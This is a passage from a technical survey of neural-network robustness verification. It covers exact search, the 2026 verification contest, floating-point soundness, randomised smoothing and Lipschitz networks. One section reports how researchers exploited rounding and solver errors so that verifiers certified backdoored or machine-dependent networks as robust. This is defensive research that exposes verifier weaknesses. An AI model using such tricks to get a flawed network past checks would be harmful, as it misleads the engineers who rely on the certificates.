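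The largest network in the study was a colour-image classifier with 107,496 units. The solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31 per cent of the images. However, the network misclassified 73 per cent of the images even without any perturbation, because the training that made it easy to verify also made it much less accurate.

### Why few unstable neurons matter

The next table shows the digit classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues tested with perturbations of up to 0.1. The second-to-last column shows how many of the nine other digits simple bounds ruled out, on average, before the search began.

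| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Rivals ruled out | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| large convolutional | certified, linear | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 |
| small convolutional | certified, linear | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| small convolutional | adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 |
| two hidden layers | adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| one hidden layer | certified, semidefinite | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 |

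A network's size is a poor predictor of how long exact search takes. The slowest network has only 500 ReLUs, and the two small convolutional networks have the same architecture but differ in time by a factor of almost 40. The number of unstable neurons explains much of this variation, because the search doesn't have to split on stable neurons. A small perturbation set keeps the number of unstable neurons low.

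With 121 unstable neurons, there are more than 10^36 possible combinations. But on the small network with certified training, the solver examined fewer than two cases per image on average. For more than half the images it examined none, because the initial bounds were enough to decide the result. Exact search is therefore fast when it starts with tight bounds and few unstable neurons, and certified training helps with both.

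When time is short, exact search can also do worse than a relaxation on some networks. On the network with 500 ReLUs, the older semidefinite verifier proved robustness for 372 images on which the exact solver timed out.

A benchmark called Relusplitter shows that the difficulty depends on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes. Its developers take a network and replace stable neurons with unstable ones without changing the output. For example, a neuron whose input z always lies between 1 and 5 simply outputs z. The expression

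3 + ReLU(z − 3) − ReLU(3 − z)

has the same value but contains two unstable neurons. S* stays exactly the same, while the bounds become looser and the search longer. An engineer who rewrites a network in the opposite direction could in principle make it easier to verify without retraining it.

### Measuring cheaper estimates against the exact answer

An exact method can also be used to measure the error of faster ones. Jordan and Dimakis used mixed-integer programming to compute local Lipschitz constants exactly. The constant is the largest slope of the network anywhere in the region, so their program has to describe the slope as well as the output. The same variables a describe both, because a neuron multiplies the slope by 1 when it is on and by 0 when it is off. In the running example, the slope is a1·(1, 1) + a2·(1, −1). Choosing 0 or 1 for each variable gives the four subset sums that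 are the corners of its zonotope, and the solver looks for the longest of them.

Jordan and Dimakis had to rule out errors in computed slopes at points where a neuron's input is exactly zero. For example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But standard software takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, and so computes a slope of 2 for this function at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that the usual calculation gives correct slopes for all networks except a set of measure zero, so a network with randomly chosen weights has zero probability of being an exception.

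They then compared the exact constants with the results of other methods. One network has 60 hidden ReLUs and distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, and its region covers perturbations of up to 0.1. The other has 70 hidden ReLUs and ten inputs and was trained on artificial data, and its region is a whole unit cube. A plus sign means the result was too high.

| Method | Kind of result | Error, digits | Time, digits | Error, artificial data |
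|---|---|---|---|---|
| random sampling | lower bound | −42% | 0.3 s | −33% |
| CLEVER | estimate | −37% | 21 s | +28% |
| exact search | exact | 0 | 69 s | 0 |
| linear relaxation of the exact program | upper bound | +39% | 0.2 s | +362% |
| FastLip | upper bound | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% |
| LipSDP | upper bound | +114% | 21 s | +39% |
| product of layer constants | upper bound | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% |

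CLEVER's estimate was too low on the digits and too high on the artificial data, so no fixed factor could correct it. The upper bounds were all valid, but their ranking by tightness differed between the two networks. LipSDP, a semidefinite method, gave by far the tightest bound on the artificial data but a looser one than the linear relaxation on the digits. Part of its error on the digits may come from converting its Euclidean constant to another measure of distance. A user could not have told from the upper bounds alone which of them was close to the exact value.

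Jordan and Dimakis also used exact Lipschitz constants to compare training methods on one artificial dataset. A common penalty on large weights raised the constant above that of a network trained without it, although one would expect the penalty to make the function smoother. Adversarial training kept the constant lowest. Faster methods would not have been reliable for this comparison, because their absolute errors grew during training. The networks had only a few dozen neurons, so these results may not extend to larger ones.

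### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues ran thirteen tools on 3,373 questions in the regular track of the 2026 verification contest. Each question, or instance, consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a condition on the output and a time limit. Related questions form a benchmark, and the rules normally cap each benchmark's total time at six hours. This leaves 100 seconds per question on colour images from 100 classes and 20 seconds per question on text classifiers. Teams could choose among three equally priced cloud computers, two of which had a graphics processor.

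In each of the 24 benchmarks, the tool with the most points scores 100 and the others score in proportion to their points. A benchmark with 12 questions about controllers therefore counts as much as the one with 1,080 questions about text. Wrong answers lose so many points that NeuralSAT settled 89 per cent of the text questions but scored zero because of penalties on 86 others.

α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It settled 3,164 questions, or 94 per cent, by proving 1,982 properties and finding 1,182 violations. The next table divides its results by type of network. In a fully connected network, every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, while a convolutional network applies the same small set of weights across a whole image. The last row includes small vision transformers, image generators and networks for database and power systems.

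| Network type | Questions | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected | 1,662 | 722 | 912 | 28 |
| convolutional and residual | 1,087 | 746 | 239 | 101 |
| other architectures | 624 | 514 | 31 | 79 |

The middle row adds up to one less than its total because α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer. The 28 undecided questions in the first row all concern seven-layer image classifiers, with about 30 seconds allowed per question, and 77 of the 79 in the last row concern vision transformers. The text classifiers account for almost a third of all questions and more than half of the violations. They are tiny, with about 4,000 parameters each, and two tools settled every question about them. Excluding these classifiers lowers the winner's share from 94 to 91 per cent.

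One benchmark encodes 3SAT formulas as networks similar to those in the proof that finding a violation is NP-complete. Four tools solved all 100 formulas, which had up to 100 variables. This is consistent with the theory, since random formulas of this size need not be hard. But no tool proved any of the 45 properties of traffic-sign classifiers whose neurons output only −1 or 1. The winner found violations of 36 and left nine undecided.

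For the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, and α,β-CROWN was next with 123. The benchmark's developers had removed questions for which an attack easily found a violation, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to reveal unsound tools. ACT's result therefore needs independent confirmation. It also affected the ranking by reducing the winner's score on this benchmark to 61.5.

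Second place went to vibecheck, which settled 3,108 questions and had no penalties. Its two developers built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It combines known methods, including mixed-integer programming and adjustable relaxations, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that the developers think may be new.

α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues report that eight teams entered that year, one of which withdrew, and that the regular track had 16 benchmarks. NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third, whereas in 2026 PyRAT was third again and NeuralSAT fourth. For 2025, the α,β-CROWN team described a way to tighten the ranges of neurons during the search, which cut its total running time by more than half on questions about the stability of controllers. The number of settled questions in the two years can't measure progress, because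 the benchmarks changed. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed for year-on-year comparison.

### How much case splitting adds

Kaulen entered a deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple in the 2026 contest. It runs an attack, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if neither the attack nor the proof succeeds. It never splits the problem into subproblems, but it computes bounds with the same library as α,β-CROWN, so comparing the two gives some idea of how much the search contributes.

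On the 16 regular benchmarks for which the contest lists results from SuperSimple, SuperSimple found 1,007 violations and α,β-CROWN found 1,087. The difference in proofs is much larger, with 544 for SuperSimple and 1,607 for α,β-CROWN. So a simple attack finds nearly as many violations as the best exact tool, but a relaxation without splitting provides only about a third as many proofs.

The ratio varies widely between benchmarks.

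| Benchmark | Questions | Proofs, SuperSimple | Proofs, α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| malware classifiers | 150 | 120 | 121 |
| seven-layer image classifiers | 180 | 21 | 25 |
| digits under realistic distortions | 72 | 53 | 64 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 54 | 139 |
| text classifiers | 1,080 | 161 | 418 |
| Relusplitter | 120 | 28 | 96 |
| database and video-streaming networks | 194 | 26 | 194 |
| colour images, 100 classes | 200 | 0 | 127 |

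For the malware classifiers, exact search adds one proof, so an engineer with a similar network could use the relaxation alone. For ACAS Xu, it more than doubles the number of proofs. The zero in the last row is largely due to the developers having removed every image that plain CROWN could certify. They filtered another image set, with 200 classes, in a similar way, and SuperSimple proved nothing there either. Without these two benchmarks, α,β-CROWN has about two and a half times as many proofs as SuperSimple.

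Even this smaller ratio probably overstates the effect of splitting. SuperSimple ran on a computer without a graphics processor, while α,β-CROWN had one and also used extra inequalities and, on smaller networks, mixed-integer programming. A fair test would run α,β-CROWN with and without splitting on the same machine. But differences in speed alone are unlikely to explain the results on ACAS Xu, because its networks are so small that computing bounds takes very little time.

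### What the competition leaves open

Every question in the contest has a fixed limit or decision boundary, so the results don't show how far S* lies from the limit. Bisection with the same tools could estimate that distance. Eight queries of 100 seconds each would take less than 14 minutes if they all finished. The contest doesn't show how often such queries would finish, because most of its limits were not deliberately set close to S*.

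The share of settled questions is also a poor guide to how often a tool would succeed on an ordinary network, because some developers removed easy questions or deliberately kept hard ones. Kaulen contributed 60 questions about image classifiers with certified training, including 36 chosen from those that α,β-CROWN had previously taken at least 100 seconds to settle or had failed to settle within 1,000 seconds. In the contest, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60. Only 5 per cent of the 60,000 questions from which Kaulen drew the sample had timed out at 1,000 seconds, though for one network it was 14 per cent.

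Most of the benchmarks use small networks or narrow perturbation sets. The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of those properties allow changes to only one of the image's 150,528 input values. Another benchmark tests whether an object classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof for such small movements is valid, but it doesn't cover the much larger movements of a robot's camera.

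Developers also adapt networks to the tools. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and they replace the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. The object detector is a version of a well-known system with a much smaller network at its core. If a company made such changes to verify an existing product, the results would apply to the changed network and not to the original product.

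## When a certified bound is wrong

All the bounds so far describe a network that computes with real numbers. A deployed network computes with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so nearly every operation ends with a rounding. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

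In real arithmetic both lines equal 1. Each layer of a network adds up hundreds or thousands of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs processed at once. Two machines can therefore compute different outputs from the same weights and input, and a proof about real numbers may not hold for either machine.

A verifier also rounds its calculations and may contain bugs. Any of these errors can put the certified bound U below the largest change the deployed program can make. The threshold argument then fails even though U ≤ T.

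### False certificates from exact verifiers

Exact search does not protect against rounding errors. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, observe that solvers can in principle handle exact arithmetic, but that the network verifiers in use do not, for the sake of speed. They tested MIPVerify, the mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues, on adversarially trained classifiers of handwritten digits and small colour images. They ran the networks with five implementations of convolution from PyTorch, a machine-learning library.

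The search for false certificates starts from an image that MIPVerify certifies and darkens it until the certificate is only just valid. It then takes the allowed input with the smallest margin and makes random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel until rounding changes the program's predicted class. The search found false certificates for all five implementations. Each implementation rounds differently, so each needed its own search. A separate test confirmed that rounding was the cause. Changing one pixel by less than a millionth made the output jump irregularly, although no ReLU switched on or off.

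Better training can't remove such images. If an image changes gradually from one the network classifies robustly to one it misclassifies, the smallest margin in the perturbation set passes continuously from positive to negative, so at some point it is positive but smaller than the rounding error. An ordinary photograph is unlikely to lie so close to the boundary, but a bisection for S* is designed to approach it. Rounding errors are therefore most likely to affect the bisection's last queries. These may also be the slowest, as Jia and Rinard found that the solver often became extremely slow near the boundary.

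Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited errors in the solver's arithmetic to make a complete verifier certify networks as robust even though they contained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the input activates. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, later ran the attack against eight set-ups of well-known verifiers. It misled three of them, including the complete verifier MIPVerify, and they attribute the failures to numerical errors in the optimisation step. DeepPoly and DeepZ, two incomplete methods that need less computation because they only propagate bounds, both detected the backdoor.

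### Networks that change with the machine

Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network computed in exact real-number arithmetic, despite any rounding in the verifier itself. It is practically sound if its bounds hold for every output the deployed program can produce.

Verifiers usually achieve theoretical soundness by outward rounding, which rounds the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up. Suppose a verifier evaluates the second sum above, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1. No step needs rounding, so the verifier's interval contains only 1. A program that adds in the other order outputs 0, which lies outside the interval. If the verifier had followed the program's order, its interval would have run from 0 to 8 and included both answers.

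A verifier can be practically sound if it uses exactly the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the deployed program. But on many systems the order varies from run to run, so the verifier would have to find the order that gives the most extreme output. Szász and colleagues prove that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find this order, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

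They tested real tools by altering a digit classifier so that its behaviour depends on the machine it runs on. The altered networks classify 98.11 per cent of test images correctly on some systems and 0.11 per cent on others. One of them, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, scored 0.11 per cent when it processed images singly and 98.11 per cent when it processed them in batches of ten. A verifier passed if it certified none of the first 100 test images. The table covers ten set-ups of eight verifiers, all claimed to be sound. The last row shows the attack by Zombori and colleagues, which two of the set-ups could not run.

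| What triggers the bad behaviour | Set-ups that passed |
|---|---|
| number format (32 or 64 bits) | 0 of 10 |
| order of additions, easy version | 10 of 10 |
| order of additions, harder version | 4 of 10 |
| order of additions, hardest version | 0 of 10 |
| an input that exploits solver error | 5 of 8 |

The four passes in the third row were partly luck, since the theory gives those verifiers no guarantee. The hardest network did not misbehave in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, so its failure is possible but has not been observed. An attacker designs the network in all these tests, which is a realistic threat if a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an outside supplier's network. The tests don't show how often rounding would make a certificate false for networks that a company trains itself.

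### How much rounding a loose bound absorbs

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether the slack in a loose bound is enough to cover rounding. The test used the 2025 certifier built by Tobler and colleagues, which compares the margin with a Lipschitz constant times the perturbation size. The certifier has a machine-checked proof of soundness and does its own computations in exact fractions, so rounding occurs only in the network.

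Murray first looked for any false certificates on classifiers of digits, clothing and small colour images. The search found 30 for each network, but only at perturbation sizes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. The sizes depend on the number format, and with 16-bit numbers they rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009.

The next search used ordinary test images and the standard perturbation sizes of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 in Euclidean distance, and it found no false certificates. A certificate can be false only if the rounding errors at the two inputs together exceed the slack, which is the amount by which the image passed the check plus the amount by which the Lipschitz bound overestimates the fall in the margin. In these networks the rounding errors are tiny and most images pass the check easily. The search was an attack, so it may have missed false certificates,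 but it is the best evidence so far that rounding rarely falsifies loose certificates for ordinarily trained 32-bit networks.

Murray then altered the weights so that large numbers arise inside the network and cancel, as in the sums at the start of this section. In real arithmetic, the networks and their certificates hardly change. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, but its rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard size, and an attack refuted 24 of these certificates. The attack also refuted 204 certificates (2.5 per cent) for the clothing classifier and 370 (7.9 per cent) for the colour-image classifier.

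The machine-checked proof contained no error. As Tobler and colleagues had pointed out, it assumes that the network computes with real numbers, which the deployed network does not do.

### Faults in the software

Bugs are harder to notice than rounding errors because nobody knows the right answer to most verification questions. If a tool wrongly reports that a property holds, the contest can penalise it only if another tool finds a counterexample. Jia and Rinard report that other researchers had seen Reluplex and MIPVerify give occasional wrong results on large benchmarks before 2020.

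*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on 26 networks trained to give wrong answers at certain chosen inputs and correct, robust answers almost everywhere else. Attacks seldom find these planted counterexamples, so the verifier has to attempt a proof. If it reports a proof for a property that has a planted counterexample, the proof must be wrong. The benchmark's 206 planted counterexamples revealed bugs in three leading verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

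The 2026 contest included 60 questions of this type. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed them, settled 59 and received one penalty. NeuralSAT settled 27 and received eight penalties, while vibecheck settled 53 and received none. On the contest's 3SAT questions, which also have known answers, SuperSimple received 14 penalties and CORA received one. Across the whole regular track, eight of the thirteen tools received at least one penalty. These counts overstate the number of false proofs, because Ladner and colleagues count both incorrect results and violations reported without a valid input.

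A developer can catch some faults in a verifier without knowing the correct answer. ACT runs sample inputs through the network and checks that the values stay inside the ranges its verifier computed. A value outside its range reveals a fault. ACT still incurred ten penalties, so sampling doesn't catch every fault.

### Why tolerance changes the question

Rounding also makes counterexamples difficult to judge. Earlier contests accepted inputs that broke the constraints by no more than a small tolerance, because the tools and the reference program round differently. In the running example, the exact maximum change in the output is 2, so the network meets a limit of 2. But if the inputs may exceed their range by 0.0001, the input (1.00005, 0) is acceptable and moves the output by 2.0001. One tool could prove the requirement and another could refute it, and both would count as correct, because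 the refutation was allowed a slightly larger input range.

Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input constraints exactly. The organisers run it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, the reference program, on an ordinary processor. If the output also satisfies the conditions for a violation exactly, the counterexample counts as correct, and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output misses those conditions by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample can't be used to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

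Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference program also rounds, so a different version or processor could reverse the result for a borderline input. The rule makes the verdict reproducible but doesn't guarantee that it holds on every machine. An engineer can avoid such borderline cases by requiring the proof to meet a stricter limit than the system needs.

### Adding the rounding error to the bound

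How much stricter the limit should be depends on the rounding error. Suppose the deployed program's output never differs from the real-number output by more than E, for any input in the perturbation set. The outputs at the reference input and at the changed input can each be wrong by E, in opposite directions, so the program's output can change by at most U + 2E. The threshold argument therefore needs

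U + 2E ≤ T.

Murray proves a version of this for classifiers. The margin the program computes must exceed K·ε plus two error terms, one for the original input and one for the whole perturbation set, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the margin. The error terms come from a layer-by-layer calculation. Each layer can magnify the errors it receives by at most its Lipschitz constant, and it adds new errors in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles.

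For a sum of n products, the new error is at most (1 + u)^n − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, where u is 2^−24 for 32-bit numbers. This bound holds for every order of addition, so it covers the case where outward rounding along a single order fails. Murray's machine-checked version covers only one order. A bound that covers every order has to be pessimistic. For the three numbers 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000, the formula allows an error of about 36, although the actual error is at most 1.

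The next table shows the effect of this pessimism on the percentage of test inputs that Murray's certifier could certify. The last column replaces some of the worst-case estimates with measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network.

| Task | Ignoring rounding | Including rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| clothing | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
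| characters, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| particle physics | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| small colour images | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The colour-image network has the same architecture as the network for 62 characters, so size doesn't explain its large loss. Its input vectors are about 207 times as long as the perturbation, compared with 35 times for the characters. Rounding errors grow with the input, while the allowance K·ε grows only with the perturbation. The new certifier certified nothing on the altered networks at the standard perturbation sizes, which is safe but not useful.

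Rounding outward throughout a more precise analysis can reduce the share of certified inputs even more. GPUPoly, a graphics-processor version of DeepPoly, has a 32-bit mode that accounts for rounding in every product. With it on, the share of the colour images that were both correctly classified and certified fell from 41.26 per cent to 0.02 per cent. Murray found the mode almost useless on four of five image classifiers, though it kept 90.46 per cent on digits. Rounding errors build up with the width and depth of the network.

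Running the network in 64-bit arithmetic removed the loss for both tools but doubled the memory needed for each number. Neither tool certified anything with 16-bit numbers. Jia and Rinard recommend another option, converting the network to integer arithmetic. Integer sums are exact in any order unless a number grows too large for its format, but the conversion changes the network, so the proof has to cover the converted version.

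Few of the leading tools take any of these precautions. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool is sound for floating-point computation, according to Kaulen and colleagues. But Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic in both the network and their own calculations. The nearly 2,000 proofs by the winner of the 2026 contest are therefore evidence about networks that compute in real arithmetic.

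### Proofs that another program can check

Including the rounding error doesn't protect against bugs in the verifier. One remedy is to prove the verifier correct, as Tobler and colleagues did. This is practical for a Lipschitz certifier because the program is small. It would be much harder for a tool that combines branch and bound, a graphics processor and a commercial optimiser. The verified certifier also uses exact fractions, which made preparing it for the colour-image network take tens of hours. Murray's version took 19.5 seconds, but nobody has formally verified its roughly 2,000 lines of Python.

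Murray developed both the proofs and the Python code with AI tools, but the proofs deserve more trust because Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, accepted them. A reader has to examine only the definitions, assumptions and theorem statements, not the steps of the proofs. The Python code has not been verified this way, but Murray audited it and found that its real-arithmetic core exactly reproduced the verified certifier's results on three networks.

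A second remedy is for the verifier to write a proof of each answer, which a small independent program checks. The verifier can then be as complicated as its developers like, because a bug in it leads to a proof that the checker rejects. In the running example with a limit of 2.5, branch and bound ended with three cases. In the case where both neurons are on, the output is 2·x1, and doubling the inequality x1 ≤ 1 shows that it is at most 2. The proof lists the cases and, for each one, the inequalities to combine and the numbers to multiply them by. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right. It can use exact fractions and doesn't have to search.

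The proof needs an entry for every case, so a long search produces a long proof. Complexity theory suggests that some safe networks have no short proof. Ladner and colleagues cite work on such proofs from 2022 onwards and describe requiring them as a long-term goal for the contest. For now, a tool can report that a property holds without supplying any evidence. Checkable proofs would show, for example, whether ACT's 200 results on vision transformers are genuine.

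With a checker, the engineer doesn't have to trust the solver's arithmetic or code, but must still account for the deployed program. If the inequalities describe the real-number network, a correct proof can still be about a different function from the one the deployed program computes, so the engineer also needs the error bound E.

### A checked bound or an unchecked exact answer

Suppose the limit in the running example is 2.5. One engineer has the semidefinite bound of 2.41 with a checked proof, and another has the exact maximum of 2 from a solver that nobody has checked. Both are below the limit, but the checked bound is better evidence because a single bug in the solver could invalidate the exact figure. If rounding can change each output by at most 0.04, the checked bound becomes U + 2E = 2.41 + 0.08 = 2.49, which is still below the limit.

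If the limit is 2.2, the checked bound can't show whether the network is safe, and the solver's answer is the only evidence that it is. That answer deserves some weight, particularly if several tools agree and the solver has passed tests with known answers. But agreement between tools is weaker evidence than it may appear, because they share methods and assumptions. All ten set-ups in the study by Szász and colleagues missed the same two altered networks. The sensible next step is to repeat the exact search with a tool that writes a proof, or to split the problem just far enough for a checked bound to fall below 2.2.

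A loose bound from an unchecked program can be wrong for the same reasons as an exact answer, although its slack may absorb small errors. The advantage of loose bounds is that they tend to come from the simplest methods, which are the easiest to verify or check.

When a solver reports a violation, the solver's reliability hardly matters as long as an engineer checks the result by running the reported input through the deployed program on the machine where it will be used.

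## Guarantees for networks too large for exact search

Exact search works mainly on small networks or narrow perturbation sets. The guarantees available for larger networks and wider perturbation sets are weaker or come with lower accuracy. Randomised smoothing certifies a modified classifier, not the original network. Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound are less accurate than ordinary ones. Sampling methods leave a small share of the perturbation set uncovered.

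### Randomised smoothing

Smoothing builds a second classifier from an ordinary network, called the base classifier. To classify an image, the smoothed classifier makes many copies with random Gaussian noise added, runs the base classifier on each, and returns the most common result. Lécuyer and colleagues proposed this defence with a loose guarantee, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter later proved a tight one in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

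Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel, and p the probability that the base classifier gives the top class for a noisy copy. With two classes, the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change of Euclidean length below

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. The formula also works for more than two classes if p is above one half, because it can treat all the rivals as one class.

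The proof considers what an attacker can do to the votes. Shifting the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the votes can change only so much. The base classifier that loses the most votes for a given p is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that classifier, a shift of length d lowers the top class's probability to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

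which is above one half as long as d is less than R. No other base classifier with the same p does worse.

This formula also gives a certified upper bound, U, on the change in the smoothed probability. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, a shift of up to 0.5 can lower the probability by at most 0.082, to 0.908, and raise it by at most 0.01. So U is 0.082, and the threshold argument applies to any limit of at least that size.

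Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone is not enough to certify a larger radius. If the base classifier has a flat boundary, the radius is exact. For a real network the true radius may be larger, and the votes don't show by how much.

### What the smoothing certificate leaves out

The certificate covers only the vote over noisy copies, so it is useful only if the deployed system takes that vote. Suppose the base classifier answers "cat" everywhere except in a tiny ball centred 0.1 away from a photograph, where it answers "dog". With thousands of pixels, almost no noisy copy lands in the ball, so p is nearly 1 and the certified radius is large. An attacker can still fool the base classifier by moving the photograph 0.1 to the centre of the ball.

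Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it from a sample of votes and uses a lower confidence bound. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that this usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input. The sample size also limits the radius. If all 10,000 copies vote for the same class, then p is at least 0.9993 at 99.9 per cent confidence, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the radius rises to only 3.8σ. A larger σ allows larger radii, but the heavier noise hides more of the image and lowers accuracy.

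At 99.9 per cent confidence, the procedure may report too large a radius for up to one input in a thousand. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, consider this unacceptable for security-critical uses and say that a higher confidence level needs many more runs. But when every vote agrees, reducing the permitted error from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many runs for the same radius. A more serious obstacle is that a system that must answer within milliseconds may not have time for thousands of runs.

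### Smoothing with a denoiser

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Later methods put a denoiser in front of the classifier. The denoiser can be a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which estimates the noise in each copy and subtracts it in one step. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together form another base classifier.

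Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the denoiser misjudges the noise and so passes unusual images to the classifier. They search for noise that makes the denoised image especially misleading and train the classifier on the result. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their denoiser and classifier, which together have 639 million parameters, certified 64 per cent of images at a radius of 1, compared with 37 per cent for Cohen and colleagues in 2019. The test covered only 100 photographs, so the sampling error is about nine points either way, and the system's five-point lead over the previous denoising method could be chance.

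Lin and colleagues try to avoid most of the runs. They approximate the network near the input with a linear formula, use it to derive an approximate distribution of the class scores, and draw the votes from that distribution. On small devices this was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing. But the confidence level covers only the error from drawing a finite number of votes. If the linear formula misses a sharp change nearby, as it would on Goodfellow's staircase, the estimate of p can be too high. Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical justification for the certificates, but an engineer relying on them needs to know how large the approximation error can be for the network being certified.

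### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

If a network has a known Lipschitz constant, a single run is enough to certify its answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the rule for a network whose whole list of class scores has constant L. With Euclidean distances, the decision can't change while the perturbation is shorter than

margin / (√2·L).

The √2 comes from the most efficient attack, which lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by the same amount t. This narrows the margin by 2t but moves the list of scores by only √2·t. With a margin of 1.5 and L = 1, the certified radius is about 1.06.

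The rule is useful only if L is small and close to the true constant. In ordinary networks, the product of the layers' constants exceeds the true constant because the directions stretched most differ from one layer to the next. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects its input and stretches all directions equally, so using one removes this source of error. In a network made of orthogonal matrices and activation functions that never increase distances, the product is 1.

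Hu and colleagues built LipNeXt in this way. During training, they multiply each orthogonal matrix by a very small rotation at each step, because adding a correction, as ordinary training does, usually destroys orthogonality. They remove the accumulated error after each pass through the data. They also prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if all it does is shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices to combine them. Its activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the entries, which keeps the size of a negative number where a ReLU would discard it.

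The next table compares results on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius, each with two billion parameters.

| Method | Radius | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 1 | 57% | 37% |
| smoothing with denoiser, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.5 | 79% | 74% |
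| smoothing with denoiser, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 1 | 79% | 64% |
| LipNeXt | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

As of 2026, LipNeXt appears to be the largest network with a non-vacuous deterministic worst-case certificate. At a radius of 1, an earlier Lipschitz network with 51 million parameters reached 14.2 per cent certified accuracy. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised its certified accuracy only from 21.1 to 22.4 per cent, so size alone seems unlikely to close the gap with smoothing. The method does much better on small colour images in ten classes. A network with 512 million parameters, trained with extra generated images, reached 92.7 per cent accuracy and 81.7 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14.

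All these radii are small for a photograph. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation of length 1 can change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness levels. If it is spread evenly over all 150,528 input values of an image, each changes by only two thirds of a level. A Euclidean certificate would need a radius of about 12 to cover the common perturbation set in which every value may change by up to 8 levels. Smoothing also covers only additive changes, as Cullen and colleagues note, and even a slight rotation of the camera can produce a change with a large Euclidean length.

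### The accuracy cost and the remaining gap

Any certified classifier must lose some accuracy. If two images from different classes lie a distance d apart, their certified radii can't add up to more than d. The architecture can reduce accuracy further because, according to *LiST* (2026), the constraint on the constant often keeps a network from producing large margins.

Developers can choose how much accuracy to give up for larger certified radii by scaling the class scores during training. Multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies both the margin and L by 10, so every certificate stays the same. But the training loss is then low even for correctly classified images with a small certified radius, so training concentrates on getting more images right. A smaller multiplier favours larger radii. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses this kind of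 control for networks that label every pixel of an image.

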